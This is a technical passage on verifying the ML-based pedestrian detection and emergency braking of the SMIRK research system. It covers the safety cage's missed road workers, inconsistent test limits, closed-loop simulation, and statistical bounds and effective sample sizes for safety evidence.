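The network alone breaks the limit on false positives, and the network with the cage breaks the limit on sequences, so neither version meets every requirement as the team wrote it. Borg and colleagues still report that the independent verification found all requirements met, because they apply a looser limit to sequences in their results.

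The cage reduces false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and raises misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. (One published table gives 2,972, which is the count for 80 metres, but the hits in the same row confirm 2,927.) These counts depend on how many images of each kind the scripts produced. There were very few images of shapes, which is partly why the increase in misses looks so large next to the drop in false positives.

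From the slices, we can work out that only 708 images within 80 metres come from the scenarios with cubes and pyramids. The pedestrian scenarios account for 24 of the 330 false positives, so in the other 306 the network mistook a shape for a person. That is 43 per cent of the shape images. Borg and colleagues attribute these errors to pyramids, not cubes. If each shape supplied half of the images, the network saw a person in well over 80 per cent of the pyramid images. The published figure is only 0.21 per cent because it divides the same errors by the total number of images.

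The cage rejected all the shapes, as the team intended, but within the same 80 metres it also rejected about 1.8 per cent of the images with a pedestrian. If we count single images and treat both hazards as equally bad, the cage does more good than harm when the car meets at least one such shape for every 24 people. SMIRK's safety case contains no estimate of this ratio. If the ODD is read literally, there are no such objects to reject, and the cage would only do harm. On a real road, the car would pass many things that are not people, but tests with grey cubes and pyramids can't show whether the network would mistake those things for people or whether the cage would reject them.

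### Finding out whom the system misses

The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent within 50 metres is less than half the limit. To see whether the misses fall evenly on everyone, the testers calculated the results again for several slices of the verification data. These are the counts for all distances:

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Misses, network alone | Misses with safety cage | Recall with safety cage |
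|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 | 96.2% |
| Female | 67,569 | 74 | 87 | 99.9% |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 | 93.6% |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 | 1,882 | 96.7% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 | 5,134 | 96.5% |
| Partly out of view | 1,031 | 165 | 226 | 78.1% |

Children seem to be the most troublesome slice of the test data, so Borg and colleagues examined them more closely. Of the 4,329 misses, 4,035 occurred more than 80 metres away, where a child is only a few pixels tall and the requirements do not apply. Within 50 metres, the system missed the boy in 0.81 per cent of images, so they concluded that it meets the requirements for children as well.

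The male slice would have failed the same check. Its only figure is the road worker. The network on its own recognises him slightly better than the woman, but the cage adds 2,546 misses for him and 13 for her, all within 50 metres of the car. The scripts are the same for every figure, so he must appear in about 29,000 images within that distance, and the cage's rejections alone give him a miss rate of almost 9 per cent. Dividing by all images instead of only those with a pedestrian, as the published tables do, lowers the rate to about 8 per cent. Both rates exceed the limit of 7 per cent.

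Shahbeigi and colleagues read robustness as applying the limit on misses to each appearance separately. On that reading, SMIRK fails its appearance requirement for road workers. It passes overall only because two of the three people in the verification data aren't road workers. Since the cage never rechecks an object it has rejected, the car probably ignores the road worker in a larger share of encounters than of images.

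The likely cause is the road worker's clothes. The autoencoder in the cage learned to reconstruct people from images of two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. Borg and colleagues explain that it receives only the contents of the detected box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian, so hardly anything in its input could be unfamiliar except the person. If so, the road worker is an anomaly as the team intended the term, because he does not resemble the training data. But he is also a pedestrian, and an emergency braking system designed as if anomalies can't be pedestrians has a flaw that no threshold can completely remove.

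The internal test did not reveal this problem. The cage increased the misses in that test from 191 to 212, spread evenly between a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual, who look much like the people in the development data. If the team had mixed all eight figures into every split, the autoencoder would have learned to reconstruct road workers, and the verification results would probably have looked as good as those of the internal test. Splitting by figure exposed the failure, but one bad result among three people is far too little to estimate how many kinds of pedestrian the cage would reject.

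The slice labels suggest broader comparisons than the data support. The "male" slice shows a road worker and the "female" slice a businesswoman, so comparing them can't separate the effect of sex from that of clothing. In the internal test data, the man and the woman have almost equal miss rates, which is some evidence that clothing explains the difference between the slices. The "children" slice shows only one boy, in jeans and a sweatshirt. His 67,534 images provide evidence about many distances and angles but hardly any about other children.

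Recall is lowest for people who are partly out of view. Borg and colleagues call this slice "occluded" and include every image in which the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the picture. Without the cage, the network had 165 misses in this slice, the same number as it had within 50 metres overall. These are almost certainly the same images, because a person has to be fairly close to be cut off by the edge. If so, the network alone missed nobody within 50 metres who was fully in view. With the cage, the system missed such people about 2,700 times.

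For people at the edge of the picture, recall is 84 per cent without the cage and 78 per cent with it, so both miss rates are more than twice the limit of 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues expected poor results here and enter them in SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour. Users of the component can consult the log, but the requirement to perform "in all situations" within the ODD still applies. The slice also covers only one kind of occlusion. The scene has no vans, for example, so the data include nobody stepping out from behind a parked one.

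### One requirement with two limits

The requirement allows 1 per cent of five-image sequences to fail, but Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results. They kept both numbers through successive versions of the paper without commenting on the difference. With the safety cage, 3,499 of 152,090 sequences (2.3 per cent) failed, which is within the 3 per cent limit but more than the 1 per cent, or about 1,520 sequences, that the requirement allows.

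Someone may simply have copied the wrong limit. They would have had no reason to notice at the internal test stage, because the result with the cage was 0.24 per cent, which passes under either limit. But on the verification data, whether the system passes depends on which limit is used. The system with the cage fails the requirement as the team specified it, and the safety case should record that.

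A limit looser than 1 per cent could be justified for occasional misses by the network. SMIRK brakes as soon as it accepts a single detection, so two misses in five images would delay braking by at most 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 4 metres. From 50 metres away, this is tolerable. But the network alone has only 201 failing sequences. The other 3,298 appear when the cage is switched on, and this reasoning doesn't apply to them because the cage does not accept a person 0.2 seconds after rejecting them.

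The pooled percentage also hides how the failures are distributed among the three figures. If the additional failing sequences follow the same distribution as the additional misses, about 6 per cent of the road worker's sequences fail. A team that raised the overall limit from 1 to 3 per cent would also be accepting that rate, probably without knowing it.

### Fixing slices and verdicts before the test

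A mismatch like this is hard to overlook if the team writes a program that reads each limit from the requirements document, calculates the indicator and prints pass or fail. The team can try the program out on the internal test data and freeze it before anyone opens the verification data. With the requirement as written, the program would have printed "fail" next to 2.3 per cent, and someone would have had to decide what to do about it.

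RISE provides a command that repeats the evaluation of SMIRK's detector, but the user has to enter the confidence threshold, and changing it shifts the balance between misses and false positives. A frozen evaluation therefore also has to fix the threshold, the version of the network and whether the cage is on. Verdicts should be based on the combination that will be in the car, which for SMIRK is the network with the cage. The very low miss rate of the network alone is useful only for finding where errors arise.

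The formula, like the limit, should be fixed before the team sees the counts, because choosing the denominator afterwards can sometimes decide whether the model passes. Borg and colleagues divide the hits by all images for the verification data as a whole, but for children they divide only by the images that contain a child, which gives 99.4 per cent within 80 metres instead of 96.1. Both values are above 93 per cent, so the choice does not change the result here.

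Slices take more judgement. SMIRK's testers chose theirs partly from the known weaknesses of object detectors and partly for reasons of fairness, and both are good sources. A list of triggering conditions is another, and it would have suggested unusual clothing. Their results point to several further rules:

- Calculate each slice at the distances where the requirement applies. Children had the most misses overall, mostly at distances that did not matter, and this drew attention away from the road worker.
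- Give each slice its own limit in advance. Without one, the testers can only remark that a result is somewhat lower than the others.
- Put several people in each slice, and let the slices differ in one property at a time. Men and women in the same range of clothes would permit a comparison of the sexes.
- Combine properties where there is a reason to. The cage adds misses in about 2 per cent of the images of runners and 1 per cent of those of walkers, but no published slice separates a running road worker from a walking one.

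Nobody can foresee every slice worth testing, so testers should keep searching after the planned evaluation. A slice found later can reveal a failure, as in the road worker example. It is much weaker as evidence that the model is safe, because testers who can keep trying slices until one passes will find one.

The team should also decide beforehand what happens after a failed test. Developers might fix the problem by retraining the autoencoder with images of road workers, raising its rejection threshold or letting the cage re-evaluate a rejected object. But if they use the verification results to choose a repair, the verification data become development data, and a good score on them no longer shows how the system performs on new people. The repaired version needs to be tested on new images of people who don't appear in any of the data used to train or repair it.

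SMIRK's team would have had trouble finding unused pedestrian figures, because its splits already use all eight. *PCICF* (2025) introduced an extension called MoreSMIRK, a collection of scenes with several pedestrians, as a dictionary for classifying crossing situations. AI Sweden lists 104 sequences of 100 images each, with up to three people following one another from either side. These sequences don't fill the gap, because SMIRK's ODD allows only one pedestrian at a time and the images don't match its camera's format, though they would be useful for a system with a wider ODD. To verify a repaired cage, the team would need new figures, several in work clothes, and would have to keep them from the developers until the repair was finished.

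## Running the complete system in the simulator

SMIRK's safety cage wrongly rejects almost 9 per cent of the images that show the road worker within 50 metres. This figure doesn't show how many road workers the car would hit, because the rejected images might all come from a few encounters or be spread across many. Since the cage never reconsiders a rejection, it would be far worse if they were spread across many. To find out, engineers have to drive the simulated car with both the network and the cage running.

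A simulator test of the complete system is *closed-loop*, because the system's actions affect what its sensors measure next. A test on stored images is *open-loop*, because the network's output does not affect which image comes next.

### Why image scores are not enough

Small errors can add up. A car at 70 km/h whose heading is one degree off drifts sideways by 34 centimetres per second, so after three seconds it is a metre out of position. Tests on stored images don't show this drift, because each image was taken from the recording car's position, whatever the network outputs. The network can therefore make the same small error on every image and still score well.

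Braking also changes the scene. Suppose a car approaches a standing person at 10 m/s and brakes fully when it is 40 metres away, at a TTC of 4 seconds. Less than 4 metres later, its speed has halved and the TTC has risen to about 7 seconds. A function that releases the brakes whenever the TTC exceeds 4 seconds would have done so by then. Tests on SMIRK's stored images can't reveal this behaviour, since the team recorded the images from a stationary car.

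Other errors, such as a badly placed box around a real pedestrian, are harmless. *MoDitector* (2025) added random noise to the output of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules. Ordinary noise caused only a few failures, and at most 17 per cent of runs failed with moderate noise. A team that treated every module error as equally urgent would spend much of its time on errors that don't cause accidents.

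*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports that practitioners use open-loop tests mainly for single components, such as perception, and closed-loop tests for the interaction between components.

### Comparing the two kinds of test

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests give different results. They tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera images on 90 scenarios they generated in a commercial simulator. In the open-loop test, a network passed if its average steering error on a scenario's images was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

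| Network | Passed both | Passed on images only | Passed in closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The verdicts differ in 46, 63 and 60 per cent of the scenarios, almost always because the network passed the image test but failed when it steered the car. This happened in 150 of the 194 image-test passes. In one run the steering error was below one degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

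These percentages depend partly on the limits. The networks failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop tests, and when networks steer this badly, any lenient limit in the image test will produce many disagreements. But the rank correlation between steering error and lane deviation, which doesn't depend on the limits, was below 0.5 for all three networks. Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which the image test would be enough, but none of their rules for predicting when the two tests would agree was right more than 71 per cent of the time.

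Newer networks still show this gap. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of a more recent driving model on 36 routes in the open simulator CARLA. They used CARLA's *driving score*, which is the share of a route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions, averaged over all routes. A car that completes 90 per cent of a route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 0.54 on that route.

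Two open-loop measures that earlier researchers designed to predict closed-loop success had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Aich and colleagues reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images about which the model was uncertain. Even this measure accounts for only about half of the variation in driving scores. Aich and colleagues also deliberately degraded some variants of the model by randomly switching off parts of the network. This widens the range of quality, so the correlation is probably lower among the good models from which a manufacturer would choose.

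Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made the comparison with a real car. They applied 72 kinds of disturbance, such as artificial snow and sensor noise, first to recorded data and then to the live sensor signals of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. A neural network steered the car from camera images in one set of runs, and a conventional system with a lidar object detector drove it in the other. The correlations between recorded and live results were 0.56 at most. The five settings with the largest steering errors on recorded images included none of the five with the highest failure rates on the road. Some individual results show how far apart the two can be:

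| Disturbance | On recorded data | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | mean squared steering error 0.80 | completed the route at the highest intensity |
| High-pass filter on the camera image | mean squared steering error 0.10 | collided at the highest intensity, after 96% of the route |
| Random thinning of lidar points | kept 74% of detections | completed the route at the highest intensity |
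| Uniform noise on the lidar points of individual objects | kept 97% of detections | collided at all three intensities |

The study covers one street and one car, and each disturbance seems to have had a single run per intensity, so chance may explain some of these contrasts. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the lidar collisions happened because parked vehicles briefly vanished from the detector's output and then reappeared. These gaps hardly affect an average but can confuse the software that plans the car's path.

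Most of these experiments concern steering, where errors accumulate. SMIRK makes one decision, so the percentages don't apply to it. The lidar result is more relevant, because briefly failing to detect a pedestrian also matters for emergency braking.

### How SMIRK's system tests work

The SMIRK team wrote its system tests in a three-part form common in software development. *Given* introduces the starting situation, *when* the event, and *then* the correct response. For example, given scenario 5, when a woman runs towards the car on a collision course, then SMIRK begins emergency braking. For objects that should not cause braking, the correct response is that SMIRK does not brake.

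The team ran the 25 pedestrian and 13 object scenarios that it had selected by pairwise testing, and logged seven quantities in each run:

- the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the time at which the radar first reported a TTC below 4 seconds
- the distance to the object at that time
- the time at which emergency braking began
- the distance to the object at that time
- whether the car hit the pedestrian
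- the car's speed at impact

A script can compare these values with the *then* part and reach a verdict without anyone watching the run. The verdict also depends on whether braking was necessary. Borg and colleagues point out that the simulator can determine this automatically by checking whether the car would hit the pedestrian without emergency braking.

This matters most for the second set of tests, in which the team repeated all 38 scenarios, randomly changing every number by up to 10 per cent. Suppose a pedestrian starts 5 metres to the side of the car's path and walks towards it at 1 m/s, and the car arrives after 5 seconds. After the changes, the pedestrian might start at 4.5 metres and walk at 1.1 m/s, and the car might be 10 per cent slower. The pedestrian would then be 1.6 metres past the middle of the path when the car arrives, and the car would miss them. If the script still required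 SMIRK to brake, it would count ghost braking as correct.

Three further tests used the logs of all these runs to check requirements. The first two checked whether the component had recognised pedestrians and rejected objects, and the third checked whether it had processed at least ten images per second. Borg, Henriksson and Socha decided in a closing meeting that the first two tests had passed. These three people come from the organisations that had developed the network, not from Infotiv.

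### The results and what they cover

SMIRK began to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, each time at the first image after the radar reported a TTC below 4 seconds. It braked in none of the 13 object scenarios, and all the varied runs also passed. The network took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and at most 51.6, well within the required limit of 100 milliseconds.

The simulated clock apparently stops while the network computes. A car at 19 m/s travels 0.4 metres in 22 milliseconds, but in the run at this speed, the published distances at the radar report and at the start of braking differ by 0.0 metres. The delay would do little harm here, but with a slower network, the same method would miss a dangerous delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore replayed recorded data on the car's own computer before driving. Some of their artificial snow took over 20 seconds to compute per lidar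 measurement, which is too slow for a moving car.

The road worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him every time. This is consistent with the image results. If the cage rejected him at the first image in 9 per cent of encounters, independently each time, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of no rejections across the four scenarios and their four varied repeats.

Another four scenarios use the business man, whose images the team had used to train the network. Nine more use the two figures from the internal test data. So only 12 scenarios test the system with the three people the team had reserved for verification, although the car's own movement is new in all 25.

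SMIRK is meant for country roads and speeds of up to 70 km/h, but in 13 of the 25 scenarios the car starts at 6 m/s (22 km/h) or less. At that speed it can stop in under 2 metres, so these tests are easy. The scenario list has a more even mix of speeds, but in at least 12 scenarios the measured initial speed is outside the listed range. Scenario 6, for example, is listed at 15 to 20 m/s, but the measured speed is 3.73 m/s. The list and the results can't both describe the same runs, and an assessor would have to check the scripts to find out which is right.

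The object tests leave a gap close to the car. The team switched the safety cage off for anything nearer than 10 metres because the autoencoder couldn't tell cylinders from people at short range. Within this distance, only the network and the simple sanity rules can prevent the car from braking for a pyramid, and the network alone classifies most pyramid images as people. The list describes the nearest objects only as closer than 25 metres, so it is unclear whether any test covered this case. A test for it would have a pyramid slide into the car's path 8 metres ahead.

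### Two collisions that counted as passes

The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. Both count as passes, because the *then* part requires only that SMIRK begins to brake. These are the published values for the two collisions and for five other runs:

| Scenario | Initial speed (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.90 | 3 | – |
| 5 | 16.00 | 0 | 15.99 |
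| 7 | 5.80 | 34 | – |
| 9 | 11.00 | 0 | 3.11 |
| 11 | 5.66 | 33 | – |
| 17 | 9.00 | 32 | – |
| 25 | 12.89 | 36 | – |

In scenario 5, a woman starts 20 metres ahead of the car and runs towards it at 3 m/s. The car drives at 16 m/s, so they approach each other at 19 m/s, and the TTC is

20 / 19 = 1.05 seconds.

With a deceleration of 10 m/s², the limit that Kaul and colleagues use for emergency braking, the car would stop after

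16² / (2 × 10) = 12.8 metres.

This takes 1.6 seconds, in which the woman runs another 4.8 metres. Together they cover 17.6 of the 20 metres, so the car would have stopped by the time she reached it.

That calculation assumes full braking from the first instant. With the European Commission's more cautious constants (a deceleration of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking), the car would need 25 metres to stop. The collision would then be unavoidable, but the car would hit her at about 10.3 m/s, 20 km/h slower than its initial speed.

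SMIRK reduced the speed by 0.01 m/s, which corresponds to one millisecond of braking at 10 m/s². Borg and colleagues attribute both collisions to the short starting distances, but in scenario 5 even moderate braking could have removed a third of the speed, so something must have delayed the brakes for almost the entire second. Either the radar reported the woman late or the brakes responded late to the command, because the logged time between the radar's report and the command is zero. The published table gives only this difference, not the times of the report and the command, so readers can't tell which.

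The same question arises in Scenario 9. A woman starts 15 metres ahead of the car, which is driving at 11 m/s, and walks diagonally towards it. The car should stop in 6 metres if it brakes at 10 m/s², or in about 13 metres with the Commission's constants. She would come 1 or 2 metres closer in that time, which leaves just enough room even for the longer stop. But the car hit her at 3.11 m/s.

The safety case covers neither the radar nor the brakes, which may be why the team chose a criterion that ends with the brake command. This is defensible for the learned component. But according to the rationale for the whole-system requirement, the car will stop if possible and otherwise slow down to make the impact less severe. Scenario 5 fails by that standard. Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, in a study for Transport Canada, cite an estimate that automatic emergency brakes could help mitigate 80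 per cent of rear-end, pedestrian and cyclist crashes if they can always stop the car. They note that sensors, actuators, vehicle dynamics and road conditions reduce the benefit in practice. A test that ends with the brake command excludes most of these limits.

### Braking too early

SMIRK may brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent, which the team takes to mean a TTC below 4 seconds. In four scenarios the car never came within 30 metres of the pedestrian. Of these, scenarios 17 and 25 are compatible with the 4-second rule. In scenario 11, however, the road worker crosses at a right angle, so a car at 5.66 m/s is 4 seconds from him at about 23 metres. The published closest distance is 33 metres, or almost 6 seconds. Scenario 7 has the same problem. Either SMIRK braked earlier than its rule permits, or these values also belong to runs that differ from the list.

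Even when SMIRK follows the rule, it brakes early. To stop just in front of a standing person who is 4 seconds away, a car needs a constant deceleration of

v² / (2 × 4v) = v / 8,

which is 2.4 m/s² at 70 km/h, the same as the Commission's value for vehicles with standing passengers. SMIRK always brakes with full force, and at 10 m/s² it could wait until about one second before impact. In the three seconds before that, an attentive driver would often brake anyway, and many pedestrians who are walking towards the road would stop at its edge.

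Every simulated pedestrian either stands in the middle of the road or keeps moving on a collision course, so braking for them is correct by definition. The only things in the simulation that SMIRK must not brake for are cones and other shapes. To test the "only if" for people, a team would add pedestrians who wait beside the road, walk along the shoulder, or cross well before the car arrives.

### Choosing a better criterion

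The same 25 runs lead to very different verdicts depending on what the *then* part requires:

| Criterion | Passed | Failed scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK begins to brake | 25 | none |
| No collision, or an impact at least 20 km/h below the initial speed | 24 | 5 |
| No collision | 23 | 5, 9 |
| No collision, and the car comes within 30 m of the pedestrian | 19 | 5, 7, 9, 11, 17, 25 |
| No collision, and the car comes within 20 m of the pedestrian | 12 | 13 scenarios |

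The last two rows detect needless braking only roughly, since 20 metres is a long way at walking pace and very little at 70 km/h. It would be fairer to limit the deceleration that the car still needed when it began to brake. Calculating that deceleration requires the distance at that moment, which the team logged but left out of the table.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that a criterion can cause. *False acceptance* occurs when the criterion is so loose that a system can pass without doing anything difficult. The paper's example is a green light that a car can drive through without changing its speed, where careful and reckless systems behave identically. *False rejection* occurs when the scenario is impossible for the vehicle, so it fails however well it drives.

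The criterion "SMIRK begins to brake" risks false acceptance, while "no collision" could cause false rejection in scenario 5 if the car's brakes are no better than the Commission assumes. Calculating what the brakes can achieve in each scenario before the run addresses both problems. The system then has to prevent the collision if the brakes can, and otherwise come close to the lowest impact speed they allow, for example within 1 m/s. This criterion also covers cases where a person runs into a car that has already stopped, since the impact speed is then zero. SMIRK would fail scenario 5 under either assumption about the brakes.

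Li and colleagues call a driving system *rational* if coping with the hardest scenarios means it can also cope with easier ones, which would let testers run only the hardest. They tested eight open driving systems, and most did not satisfy this property or a related one, that a system which completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. SMIRK's results are also a reason for caution. The car stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian from 18.90 m/s in scenario 4 but hit her from 11 m/s in scenario 9. The scenarios also differ in distance and direction, so this doesn't prove that SMIRK is irrational, but it does show that speed alone is a poor guide to which tests are hard.

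### Testing models that drive end to end

Many current driving models are *end-to-end*, meaning they turn camera images directly into a path or control commands without a separate pedestrian detector. Testers can't count the pedestrians such a model misses, so their main evidence is how the car behaves.

Researchers increasingly test such models in scenes reconstructed from recordings of real drives. The simulator renders what the cameras would see wherever the model takes the car, even if the recording car was never there. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open driver assistance software openpilot, uses three simulators of this kind, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, as well as the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM. NVIDIA has also organised a public closed-loop challenge on AlpaSim. *TacitVLA* (2026) lists the challenge's protocol and selected scenes in its references.

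For *Lao Siji*, the researchers also checked their test setup by running another team's model through it and comparing the results with the published ones for each scene. The average difference was 0.014, with a confidence interval that included zero. A SMIRK tester could do a similar check with the published scenarios, since RISE provides a command for running the system tests, and would soon find out which of the conflicting speeds are correct.

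In *Lao Siji*'s AlpaSim tests, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. If the recorded driver stopped to let a woman cross, she also crosses in front of a model that fails to stop, although a real pedestrian might wait. This makes the test strict but usable for missed pedestrians. It is less suitable for ghost braking, where much of the danger comes from the car behind. A replayed car keeps its recorded speed, so it can hit the model's car when the model brakes only slightly harder than the recorded driver did, while a real driver might have had time to react. Before the runs, the testers have to either decide whether such a collision counts against the model or give the car behind a simulated driver that can brake.

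## Deciding how much test evidence is enough

SMIRK began to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in all 25 varied repeats. However, a system that fails in one run out of a hundred would have a 60 per cent chance of passing all 50 runs. Before the first run, a team should calculate how many runs it needs to rule out such a system.

### The zero-failure bound

Let a be the highest failure probability per run that the team can accept. A system that fails with exactly this probability passes one run with probability 1 − a and, if the runs are independent, n runs in a row with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The team wants such a system to pass the whole test only rarely, with a probability of at most d:

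(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − a), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − a)

With d = 0.05, the team needs 299 runs without a failure for a limit a of 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent and 29,956 for 0.01 per cent. These numbers are close to 3/a, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The invented risk budget for missed pedestrians allowed one miss in 10,000 dangerous encounters, so showing that a system stays within it would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

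Engineers describe such a result as "95 per cent confidence", which is easy to misread. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this means a test without failures would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the true failure rate were above the limit. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

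The error probability d is also a choice. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level and uses 67 per cent in its example. At that level, 111 runs are enough for a limit of 1 per cent, but a system exactly at the limit would still pass one time in three.

A system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure probability is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it completes 299 runs without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, it still fails the test about one time in four. A team that expects an occasional failure can plan 473 runs and allow one, but it has to decide this before testing starts. If it plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a system at the limit passes with a probability of 7.6 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

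### What fifty passed runs show

Solving the same inequality for a gives the bound that a given number of passes supports:

a = 1 − d^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

Fifty independent passes therefore rule out failure probabilities above 5.8 per cent, which is almost 600 times the limit in the invented risk budget.

SMIRK's runs don't support even this figure. The second 25 runs are slightly varied copies of the first 25. If each copy was certain to end like its original, there were only 25 trials, and the bound is 11 per cent. A "pass" also means only that SMIRK began to brake, so two of the first 25 runs passed despite ending in collisions. Counting those two as failures would raise the bound to 23 per cent.

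The more serious problem is that the formula assumes each run is a random draw from the encounters the car will have, but the team chose the scenarios. Suppose a car never brakes for a road worker standing in the middle of the road, and one dangerous encounter in ten is of this kind. If the car had no other weakness, it would have a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50 random encounters. But it would be certain to pass SMIRK's 50 runs, however many times the team repeated them, because the scenario list contains no such encounter.

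A long list of tests can also contain few distinct ones. Li and colleagues describe 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. If all 52 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.6 per cent if they were treated as independent, but 53 per cent if only the 4 distinct scenarios were counted.

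To use the formula, testers must draw scenarios at random, each with the probability it has in real use. Software engineers call these probabilities the *operational profile*. Salako and Zhao (2022) require this for their own statistical methods in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. For an emergency brake, the team would write down how often each walking speed, distance, direction and style of clothing occurs in dangerous encounters with pedestrians, and a script would draw every run from these distributions.

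### Why thousands of images are not thousands of trials

SMIRK's verification data contain 202,712 images with a pedestrian. If these were independent trials, a network that missed no pedestrians would have an upper bound of about 0.0015 per cent on its miss rate. But the images are not independent, because they come from only 1,848 scripted walks by three figures, and successive images are nearly identical.

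The usual correction converts the number of images N into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would carry as much information. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives the standard approximation for a correlation ρ between neighbours:

N_eff ≈ N (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

A detector might miss 7 per cent of all images but 90 per cent of those that come straight after a miss. By a formula that Salako and Zhao use for successive runs, the correlation between one result and the next is (0.90 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 0.89. A thousand images then provide about as much evidence as 57 independent ones.

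Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, give a more extreme example for software that estimates a vehicle's position from lidar scans. With 1,000 scans and a correlation of 0.99, an analyst who treats the scans as independent reports the average error to within 0.06 centimetres. The correct margin is 0.83 centimetres, because the 1,000 scans provide only as much information as five or six independent ones.

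This approximation assumes that the correlation fades as images get further apart. Some causes of failure don't fade, such as a road worker's clothes, which are the same in the first image and the last. For data in groups of m, with a correlation r between any two members of a group, the effective size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) r).

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) reports on 176 image sequences from simulated drone flights, made by rendering each of 22 scripted flight paths eight times. Sequences from the same path had a correlation of 0.68 on one measured quantity and 0.83 on another, so the 176 sequences provide about as much evidence as 26 to 31 independent ones. Rendering the same script with a new background adds much less evidence than writing a new script.

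In SMIRK's data, each of the three pedestrian figures appears in about 67,600 images. Even if two images of the same figure had a correlation of only 0.01, all the pedestrian images together would give only as much information as about 300 independent images. For estimating what share of all kinds of pedestrian the system rejects, the sample size is three. Three passes would rule out only shares above 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the system did not pass with the road worker.

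Rønning and colleagues recommend the *block bootstrap*, which estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole stretches of a recording instead of single scans. Each stretch must last longer than the correlation. This works for an average error but not for a test without failures, because every resample would also have no failures and the estimated margin would be zero. In that case, it is safe to count each encounter or recording as one trial.

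### A target met in one condition and tested in another

Patel and Jung measured how much this choice of unit matters. They also asked whether a detector that meets its performance target in one condition, such as clear weather, meets it in another, such as rain.

Their detector finds cars in lidar scans using an *ensemble* of four neural networks with the same design (PointPillars), each trained from a different random start. At least three have to agree before the ensemble reports a car. Two indicators measure how uncertain the detection is. The spatial indicator rises when the networks' boxes overlap poorly, and the existence indicator rises when their confidence is low. The system rejects a detection if its indicator is above a threshold, much as SMIRK's safety cage rejects unfamiliar images.

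The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each scan and averaged over all scans. Patel and Jung set limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent before calculating any results, and added 5 and 10 per cent for exploration only. In each condition, they tested candidate thresholds from the strictest upwards, stopped when the data first failed to show that the target was met, and kept the previous threshold. If the scans are independent, the probability that the chosen threshold leads to an average share above the limit is at most 5 per cent. This bound applies only to the condition that supplied the data.

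Their *applicability test* takes this threshold unchanged into another condition and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. It has three outcomes:

- *Applicable*: the whole interval is within the limit.
- *Not applicable*: the whole interval is above the limit.
- *Not determined*: the limit falls inside the interval, so the data settle nothing.

If the data are independent, the probability of a wrong verdict of either of the first two kinds is at most 2.5 per cent. A safety case that relies on several verdicts has to divide the error probability among them.

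The scans came from the validation sets of two public datasets. KITTI supplied 3,769 scans from 45 drives, and nuScenes supplied 6,019 scans from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Patel and Jung transferred thresholds between near and far cars, with the boundary at 34.8 metres for KITTI and 21.4 metres for nuScenes, and between clear weather and rain in nuScenes. As a control, they transferred thresholds between the two datasets, each with its own detector. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

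When each scan was counted as a trial, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1 per cent limit, the spatial threshold from nuScenes was not applicable to KITTI in all five divisions. Two changes of distance gave the same verdict, one in a single division and the other in three, but no change of weather did. At the exploratory limit of 10 per cent, thresholds transferred from near to far and from clear weather to rain were not applicable for at least one indicator in at least four divisions, while those transferred in the reverse directions were always applicable. No threshold could pass at the 0.1 per cent limit, because selecting one takes at least 2,995 scans and no condition had that many.

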